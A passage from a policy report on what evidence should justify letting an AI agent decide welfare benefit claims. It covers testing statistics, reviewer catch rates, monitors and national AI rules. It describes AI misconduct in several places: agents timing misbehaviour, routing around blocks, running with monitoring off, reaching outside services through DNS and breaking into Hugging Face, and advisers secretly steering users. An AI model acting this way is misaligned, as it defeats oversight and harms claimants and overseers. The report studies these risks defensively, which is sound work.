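Flight experience covers part of the remaining 1%. An aircraft type may have made only about 1,000 test flights before certification, too few to be strong evidence about its whole service life. But they may be enough for a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of why certification works and proposed experiments to check it.

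The safety record of airliner software is very good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Rushby had warned that most software errors come from wrong requirements, and evidence that the code matches its requirements gives little protection against such errors.

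The aviation approach works poorly for the AI model inside an agent. Engineers can't trace a language model's behaviour back to written requirements, and nobody would put the chance that it has no faults near 99%. With $q$ close to zero, only the second term matters, and the chance of a clean record falls steadily as the number of cases grows. The approach works much better for the software around the model. A short program that rejects every payment above $1,000 is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. An agency that needs a particular disaster to be extremely unlikely should therefore rely on such a program to prevent it where possible.

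It also has to make sure the safeguards don't share a weakness. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety, treats multiple failures as a single failure unless engineers can show they are independent. Under US rules, no single failure may be catastrophic. By that standard, a benefits agent and a second AI model that checks its work would often count as one safeguard.

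### The driverless car record

A useful operating record can build up much faster when the failures happen more often than once in a billion hours. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars did no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

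Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached that distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo has reported adding more than 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

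These results are clear because serious injuries are much more common than deaths, and because the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is very large. If the cars had been only 5% safer, 271 million miles would have been far too few to show it. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate one.

The comparison covers ordinary city streets but not freeways, in places with little snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's figures average over many software releases, and the version now on the road may perform differently. Its confidence intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent, although one bad update could affect every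 car.

None of this could plausibly explain away the difference between three crashes and 58 on the streets where the cars drive. But the crash data accumulated only after the cars were in service. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each release is ready, and treats the data as a later check on that process.

A benefits agency could collect cases even faster than Waymo collects miles, but its failures would be harder to count. People usually notice a serious crash, and American law requires companies like Waymo to report it, but some claimants who are wrongly refused never appeal.

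### An agent that picks its moment

All these calculations treat failures as random. They say little about an agent that behaves well only until misbehaviour becomes worthwhile.

People who propose statistical certificates for AI accept this limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. Levy and Perl follow aviation in modelling failures as natural and random, and do not claim that their method covers malicious attacks. The FAA's guidance similarly excludes sabotage from its definition of external events.

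An outsider can also choose when the agent fails, even if the agent is honest. Suppose one kind of letter in 10,000 tricks the benefits agent into approving a false claim. That error would be rare in ordinary service, but a fraudster who discovers the trick can send the same kind of letter every time, and the agent's low average error rate won't protect the agency.

Random auditing partly solves this problem. The agency can let the agent decide a year's claims and only then draw 30,000 of them at random to check, so the agent can't behave better on the sample. If the auditors find no errors, the bound of one in 10,000 holds for that year's claims, whatever the agent's motives and however its errors cluster, because the randomness comes from the auditors' draw. The bound does depend on the auditors recognising bad decisions.

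Such an audit can show that an agent did not misbehave often. It is much weaker evidence against a single deliberate act, because one bad decision among 2 million has only a 1.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 30,000. It also does not prevent the agent from behaving differently next year.

The agency should also count the occasions when the agent could have done serious harm, rather than all the claims it decided. If a configuration mistake gave the agent ten chances in a year to raise its own payment limit, and it took none of them, those ten occasions rule out only misuse rates above about 26%. The other 2 million decisions add little, because the agent had no such opportunity in them.

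## Whether human review can make up for missing evidence

Testing can seldom rule out an agent's rarest or most deliberate failures. Company policies and many government rules deal with this by having a person review what the agent does. The reviewer has to see a bad decision, recognise it and stop it in time, which is hard when an agent makes 8,000 decisions a day.

### How much people read at AI companies

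The companies that build AI agents also use them heavily, and have published more than most organisations about how they supervise their agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Apollo Research, collects the figures. Anthropic estimated that its agents led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

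Very little of this activity gets a human safety review. Pistillo and colleagues put the share below 0.01% in one place and at about 0.0001% in another. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, which is one in every one to two million (0.00005% to 0.0001%) and one in 2,000 of those flagged. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the coding agents' sessions went to a person. The 0.01% figure is therefore a ceiling that covers both companies.

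These numbers leave out the engineers who check the work of their own agents, so people review more of that work than the figures suggest. Reviewing 50 transcripts might be enough if they were the worst 50. But Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the AI summaries that help to narrow down the flags, or the human reviews at the end. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

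There is also pressure to review less. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Each check the company removes therefore speeds up the work.

### The review load for the benefits agent

If the benefits agency reviewed the same share of decisions as Anthropic, its staff would read one or two claims a year. The agency could review far more. In the table, a flag means software has picked out a claim for a person to check, and each reviewer works about 1,670 hours a year.

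| Share of claims flagged | Claims to review each year | Reviewers needed at 10 minutes a claim | Reviewers needed at 45 minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 40,000 | 4 | 18 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 20 | 90 |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 200 | 900 |

Ten minutes might be enough to compare a renewal with the rent record. A disputed disability claim could easily take 45.

The agency could probably staff the 2% row, but the results might be disappointing. Suppose the agent makes 8,000 wrong decisions a year, and the 40,000 flagged claims include half of them. If reviewers notice 60% of the errors in front of them, they correct 2,400. They also see 36,000 correct decisions, and if they overturn 2% of these, they add 720 errors. The total falls from 8,000 to 6,320, or by about a fifth. Giving reviewers more time wouldn't help with the other 4,000 errors, which are in claims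 that weren't flagged.

### Experts who follow the agent

Even 60% may be optimistic. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how far experts defer to an agent. Fifty analysts experienced in working out causes from data used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices of method on which competent people could differ, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) explains that one choice was whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent.

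For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%. The trial didn't randomly assign anyone to work without an agent, so it compared analysts whose agents leaned one way with analysts whose agents leaned the other. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agents' leanings on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned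 the agent.

Both options were defensible, so the trial didn't measure how often experts accept a plain mistake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists other limits. The trial used one task with made-up data, the analysts were new to farming, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 analysts had started. Some analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. Still, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

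The researchers had told the agent to take a side, but agents also favour some options without being told to. In a separate check, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the benefits agent similarly favoured one reading of, say, the rule on when two people who share a flat count as a couple, it would apply that reading to thousands of claimants, and a caseworker would sign each decision.

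But taking the agent away might make the work worse. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), also in Chinese, reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Eleven self-selected people are weak evidence, but the gap is large enough that an agency should probably still let the agent do the calculations.

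Reviewers may not notice a hidden aim either. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which 233 people took advice from an AI on financial and emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of people still called those advisers helpful. The participants were not trained reviewers, and nobody had asked them to look for manipulation.

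Even skilled reviewers can do worse with a computer aid. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without one. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six is a small group, but an agency shouldn't assume that its most senior caseworkers are immune to this effect.

Some evidence is more reassuring. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal about an algorithm used on childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. People may also defer to any competent adviser, which would still be a bigger problem with an AI agent because one agent advises on every claim.

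In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. He also thought the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and to submit its justification for public review.

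He seems too pessimistic about simple checks, such as comparing a payment with a rent record. But he is right to demand evidence, even for these. If an agency can't show that its agent is accurate, it shouldn't rely on reviewers whose accuracy it has never measured.

### Two and a half hours

A reviewer who recognises the problem may still act too late. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used the internet's address look-up system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run went on for another two and a half hours. The benefits agent, which handles 1,000 claims an hour, would decide 2,500 in that time.

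Most of the delay came after a person was already looking, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Warnings can also go unheeded for much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of trouble weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A serious fault may also produce more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, the backlog would last almost two years. They accept that reviewers would speed up in an emergency. The benefits agency's four reviewers normally get 160 flags a day between them and spend ten minutes on each. If a large employer's faulty payroll file pushed the flagged share from 2% to 20%, they would get 1,600 a day, and would have to either cut their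 time to one minute per flag or let the queue grow rapidly.

Pausing the agent first and investigating afterwards would be safer. Software could suspend the agent's power to stop payments whenever flags passed a set level, and only a named official could restore it. Blocking single actions is weaker, because agents keep looking for ways around the block. A full pause suits a benefits office well, since claimants are still paid while staff investigate. A pause would do more harm if the agent were defending a network during an attack.

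### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A seeded-flaw test measures how well reviewers work. Testers plant known faults among the reviewers' cases and count the share the reviewers catch. The US Transportation Security Administration does this at airports by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether screeners spot them. The tests help only if somebody uses the results. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office told the agency to make sure its data were complete and fully used.

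US clinical laboratories must analyse test samples whose correct results only the tester knows. Staff must handle them like patients' samples, and laboratories that do badly face sanctions. The usual pass mark is 80% for each kind of test, but it is 100% for blood groups because a mistake there can kill a patient.

AI companies have started to test their monitors in this way. Apollo has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who follow those monitors, and they want a test that covers the whole chain. Apollo runs such tests for AI companies, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the airport and laboratory precedents are independent of Apollo.

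A benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. A small team outside the review unit copies real claims and alters them so that the agent's decision is wrong. It takes some errors from past appeals and some from the agent's own record. For others, it has an AI write the most persuasive case it can for the wrong decision.
2. The team puts these files into the agent's ordinary output before the software decides what to flag, so the test covers the flagging as well as the reviewers. The payment system holds every decision on a planted file, and no real claimant gains or loses.
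3. The team keeps the planted errors rare, at perhaps one in 100 of the files that reviewers see. If they were common, reviewers would learn to expect them.
4. It also plants correct decisions that look odd, and counts how many the reviewers wrongly overturn.
5. It records the type of error, how busy the day was and how long the correction took, and then tells the reviewer which file was planted.

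The results will probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, because people take more care when they suspect a test. The team could check for this by carefully rechecking ordinary files that reviewers had approved and comparing the two sets of results.

### What catch rate would be enough

Review can count as evidence if the agency knows its end-to-end catch rate, meaning the share of all the agent's errors that somebody corrects before they do harm. Let $U$ be the highest error rate that testing hasn't ruled out, $T$ the highest rate the agency can accept, and $c$ the catch rate. At most $U(1-c)$ of decisions will then be uncorrected errors, so the agency needs

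$$c \ge 1 - \frac{T}{U}$$

The table shows how many planted errors it would take to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, if reviewers catch or miss each one independently:

| Error rate not ruled out | Error rate the agency can accept | Catch rate needed | Test result that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 80% | At most 13 missed out of 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | None missed out of 300 |
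| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | None missed out of 3,000 |

The first row is realistic for simple errors, but the last row is unrealistic given how people behave in these studies. Good review can therefore make up for evidence that falls short by a factor of about five, but not by a factor of 1,000. At the 2% flag rate, the reviewers in the earlier example catch only 30% of errors, which would lower a bound of one in 1,000 to about one in 1,400.

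The agency should measure how often reviewers catch each type of error. They might catch 95% of wrong rent figures but only 20% of wrong medical judgements, and an average would hide the second number. The agency should also use results from busy weeks, and repeat the test when staffing or the workload changes.

The share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch does not fully predict how well they would do against an agent that is trying to deceive them, because such an agent could choose the errors they are worst at spotting. The persuasive cases in step 1 are meant to measure this, but they are limited by the skill of the AI that writes them.

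### Selective review, appeals and AI monitors

People who favour handover can reply that caseworkers shouldn't be skimming every decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people should be able to step in when it matters, without approving every action. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent seem to work this way, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents of various kinds, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share of the benefits agent's decisions were irreversible, a team of about seven people could spend 45 minutes reviewing each of them.

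That would be a much better use of reviewers, provided the right cases reach them. Anthropic's figure comes from its own model's estimates, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so a benefits office could have a much higher share. It also matters who picks the cases. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers may rely too much on agents, including assuming that the agent will ask for help when it needs to, though the list is conceptual and has no data behind it. Anthropic did find that its coding agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, but it warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Because an agent that has confidently misread a rule has no reason to ask, the agency should choose cases by fixed criteria, such as every decision that ends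 someone's only income, and add a random sample of the rest.

Appeals bring in somebody who knows the facts and has a strong reason to check them. A claimant can see that the agent has the wrong number of children on file, an error a caseworker might never discover. But appeals miss most overpayments, as well as wrongful refusals that claimants don't challenge. If 2,000 people were wrongly refused and a quarter appealed, 1,500 errors would stand even if every appeal succeeded. The agency can estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong by reopening a random sample of them. Appeals also come after the harm, unless payments continue until the appeal is decided.

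AI monitors can read every claim without getting tired or rushing. But they may miss the same errors as the agent, and they may not always be running. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents have started work with the monitoring switched off. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. A blanket instruction to ignore earlier claims may backfire, because suppressing their influence can also remove helpful corrections.

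An agency could have the monitor reach a verdict from the original records before showing it the agent's reasoning. The agency can also test a monitor far more thoroughly than it can test a human reviewer, by giving it thousands of planted errors in a night. Many of these should be real mistakes made by the agent's own model, because a monitor built on a related model is most likely to miss those.

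## What government rules now require

A benefits agency that wants to hand decisions to an AI agent already has rules or official advice to follow. Canada, Australia, Singapore, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all expect agencies or suppliers to test AI before use, and most want a named person to answer for the results. They set out steps to complete but mostly let the agency or its supplier decide how good the results have to be, and none sets a maximum failure rate for all agents.

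The strictest requirements also cover only some systems, so a lot depends on how an agency classifies its agent.

### Canada's impact levels

Federal departments in Canada must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions about clients, including software that only applies fixed rules. A department fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines most of what the department must do.

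Under the directive's April 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without a person. At Levels III and IV, where the effects on people are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. An agent therefore could not decide a Level III claim by itself, however well it did in tests. Level III systems also need approval from the deputy head, who is the department's most senior civil servant, and Level IV systems need it from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

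From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. Level IV requires two experts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows academics, labour unions and outside vendors, among others, to act as reviewers. A union of caseworkers would probably look hard for faults, but the department doesn't have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is good enough.

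The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. A score above 50% puts a system at Level III, and one above 75% puts it at Level IV. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as audit trails, privacy checks and consultation. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

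If the benefits agent scores 90 risk points, or 53%, it is at Level III and caseworkers must make the final decisions. If the agency has enough mitigation measures, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves the agent to Level II. It may then decide alone, although nobody has produced new evidence about how often it is wrong.

The questions about the decision and its impact carry only 60 of the 169 points. A system with the maximum score on all of them would still be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. Few real systems would score nothing elsewhere, since using personal data adds points, but the example shows how far other questions can dilute the effect of harm to a claimant on the total score. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer on questions about risk.

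The Government of Canada supplemented the directive with a guide on agentic AI. The guide is advisory, but it is stricter than the directive in one respect. A person should confirm any agent action that would change something in another system, such as sending a letter, spending money or updating a record, before it happens, unless the likely impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is trivially reversible. Departments should test agents with unusual cases and hostile inputs, begin in a controlled environment and expand gradually. They should also plan how much human oversight the agent will need and how to pay for it.

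The guide doesn't define "demonstrably low". Renewing a $700 housing payment changes a record and spends money, and recovering that money from a tenant who has already paid the rent is not easy. On a strict reading, a caseworker would have to confirm each renewal, so no control would be handed to the agent.

### High-impact AI in the United States

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets the rules for most federal agencies' use of AI. The main requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, checking continuing eligibility, detecting fraud or setting penalties. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining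 in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the AI doesn't meet the definition.

An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate the system, provide suitable human oversight, let people appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. If the vendor won't give access to its model, the agency can test the model by sending it cases and observing the answers.

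The impact assessment comes closest to a safety case. It must set out the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. Someone within the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

This is a reasonable outline, but an agency could satisfy it with very little evidence. The agency may use "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" to compare the system with the existing process, so it could describe the benefits in words without measuring its caseworkers' error rate. The reviewer may point out gaps but can't block the launch. OMB also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the programme's results accept the risk. That official knows the work best, but probably also wants to clear the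 backlog.

A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices after finding, in writing, that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size for a pilot. The exemption makes good sense for a parallel trial in which the agent makes no payments, but much less for a six-month pilot on real renewals.

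OMB's requirements also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A federal system built like Michigan's MiDAS might therefore need none of this evidence, though Canada's directive would cover such a system.

### How classification decides the evidence

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, sent agencies a memo on using AI in hiring. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists employment decisions among the AI uses it presumes to be high-impact. But OPM concluded that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants and check files before an offer is mostly not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

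The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) reasons that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision. OPM says that human oversight alone is not enough for an exemption, and that the official's independent review is what justifies the decision. It thinks overly cautious agencies have been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and that this slows hiring and lowers its quality.

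Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicants. As Alder reports, he pointed out that a tool could assess and summarise a candidate, recommend whether to hire them, and greatly affect the outcome without being subject to any of the minimum practices.

Under the same reading, if the benefits agent stops payments by itself, it is plainly a principal basis for the decision, and the agency needs tests, an impact assessment and a signature. If the agent recommends stopping a payment and a caseworker reviews the file and agrees, an official could argue that the agency needs none of these. Asking for more evidence as the agent gains authority is sensible, but this distinction depends on whether the caseworker's review is really independent. In Anthropic's trial, even experienced analysts usually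 went along with their agent.

An agency can test how independent its reviewers are by planting errors in the agent's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. But agencies can skip this kind of testing for systems in the lower class. They should have to show that the review works before they use it to justify putting a system in that class.

### After the April deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact systems or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done.

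The deadline had some effect. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every AI use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems in use, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew or retired four others.

Other agencies' records were less complete. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished an independent review and that the monitoring plan was still in progress. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact systems. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and didn't respond.

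The Environmental Protection Agency moved a records system out of the high-impact category, and the Department of Energy did the same with two office assistants at a national laboratory. These changes may well have been correct, because an office assistant seldom makes decisions about people's rights, but they also removed the duty to produce evidence. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One likely reason is that a waiver needs specific grounds and yearly renewal, while an agency that reclassifies a system has much less to keep justifying.

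The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI, although OMB's list of such uses includes deciding on loans. The agency may not use AI for that, but in September its inspector general said it needed better classifications for high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The following month, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

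Agencies may also lack the staff for the oversight that OMB requires. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would let agents do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the network. These conditions limit the damage an agent can do, but a benefits agency would also need evidence that the agent's decisions are right, which they don't provide. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people in the loop.

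### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union comes closest to requiring a numerical standard. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use.

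Somebody therefore has to write down a pass mark before the test, much as Pistillo and Stix proposed for US national security agencies. But the Act doesn't set the mark, and providers have a commercial reason to choose an easy one. For benefits systems, the provider also checks its own compliance and signs the declaration, with no outside assessor. The agency must then assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

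The Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. The agency must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require them to approve every decision, but EU data protection law separately restricts decisions with legal effects that no person takes part in.

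For exceptional reasons, such as public security, a national authority can allow a system into use before its assessment is complete. A provider can conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. This second exception is harder to use than OPM's because it never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that evaluates a claimant's finances and household is probably profiling them.

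The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to a benefits agency. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Guidance from Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Australian Government describes the agentic addendum to its AI technical standard as best-practice guidance, though many of its criteria use the word "must". The evaluation criteria, numbered AGT.6.1 to AGT.6.4, cover the agent, its tools, its environment and its memory. Under these criteria, agencies test the agent against unexpected inputs and attacks, and measure how often it completes its tasks, which they can do by comparing its results with cases whose correct answers they know. They also check that it picks the right tool, passes on the right details and retrieves the right information from memory, and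 they revalidate the agent periodically.

The Australian criteria fit agents better than the American practices do. A benefits agent could look up the wrong person's earnings and still reach the right decision by luck, and testers following AGT.6.2 would check for that mistake. But the Australian Government requires agencies to measure the success rate without saying what rate is high enough. For oversight, it accepts either a person who approves actions or one who watches and intervenes. It also wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and a person must be accountable for the agent's decisions.

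Singapore's guidance is more practical. IMDA, the country's regulator for media and digital technology, updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and applies to companies as well as public bodies. IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow in conditions close to real service, and repeating the same tests several times with small variations. It then recommends introducing the agent gradually and requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. If the approver can't be reached, the software should refuse the action.

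To check that reviewers are still scrutinising the agent's actions, IMDA suggests tracking how often they overrule it and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate can be a sign that reviewers approve everything, but an accurate agent would produce the same rate. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would help distinguish the two. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, whereas the Australian Government suggests recording that reasoning to help explain the agent's decisions. The reasoning is worth recording, but it doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules.

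One of IMDA's examples from real deployments is Dayos, a software company that scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The benefits agency could sort its claims in the same way. But although Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on licences, it doesn't report an error rate for the automated requests, so another organisation can't tell whether automating 60% was too much.

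In an example closer to the benefits agency's work, Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that help people apply for social assistance. Testers gave an agent personal details that the application didn't need, and it included them anyway in a significant number of cases. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant or treated everything it had been given as required. A test that only checked whether the form was complete would have missed this.

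The United Kingdom's cross-government testing framework is also guidance. It helps teams plan tests in proportion to the risk and keep testing after launch, but lets each team set its own pass mark. Since 1998, British social security legislation has allowed a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. The legislation doesn't require any particular evidence that the computer is accurate.

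Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, assuming that it may behave unexpectedly, and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains. This is good advice for limiting the damage from a hijacked or faulty agent, but it does little to address an agent that stays within its permissions and refuses people it should not refuse.

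### The rules compared

| Rule or guidance | Evidence before the agent acts | Who signs or answers | What an agency can skip | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: directive (2023 text) | Impact questionnaire, bias tests, expert review from Level II | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | Expert review at Level I; the text has no waiver procedure | None |
| Canada: agentic guide | Tests with unusual and hostile inputs, then gradual expansion | A named owner | Human confirmation, if impact is low and the action trivially reversible | None |
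| Australia: agentic addendum | Measured success rates; tests of tools, environment and memory | An accountable person; the evaluation criteria require no signature | The evaluation criteria list no exceptions | None |
| Singapore: model framework | Repeated tests of whole workflows, then gradual rollout | Whoever the organisation chooses | Everything, since it is voluntary | None |
| United States: M-25-21 | Tests, impact assessment, review within the agency | The official who accepts the risk | Any practice, by waiver; all of them, for a pilot | None |
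| European Union: AI Act (benefits duties from December 2027) | Tests against thresholds fixed in advance, declared accuracy, rights assessment | The provider signs a declaration | Prior assessment, in exceptional cases | The provider sets it |
| United Kingdom: testing framework | Tests in proportion to risk | Left to the department | It is guidance | None |
| Joint cybersecurity advice | Security checks, starting with low-risk tasks | Left to the organisation | It is guidance | None |

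### Whether rules should set a number

Governments have good reason to prescribe a process instead of a failure rate, because tasks differ too much for one rate to suit them all. One error in a thousand would be excellent for an agent that sorts mail, but terrible for one that could cut off people's only income. A rate strict enough for the second agent would keep useful agents from sorting mail.

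Agencies can also game a numerical error limit. If the rule allowed four errors in a thousand, an agency could test the agent on easy renewals, or count as errors only the decisions that claimants successfully appealed. Officials might also stop looking for faults once the agent had passed. Some process requirements, such as an appeal heard by a person, are valuable to claimants whatever the error rate. British nuclear regulators had similar reasons for setting goals and letting operators justify how they met them.

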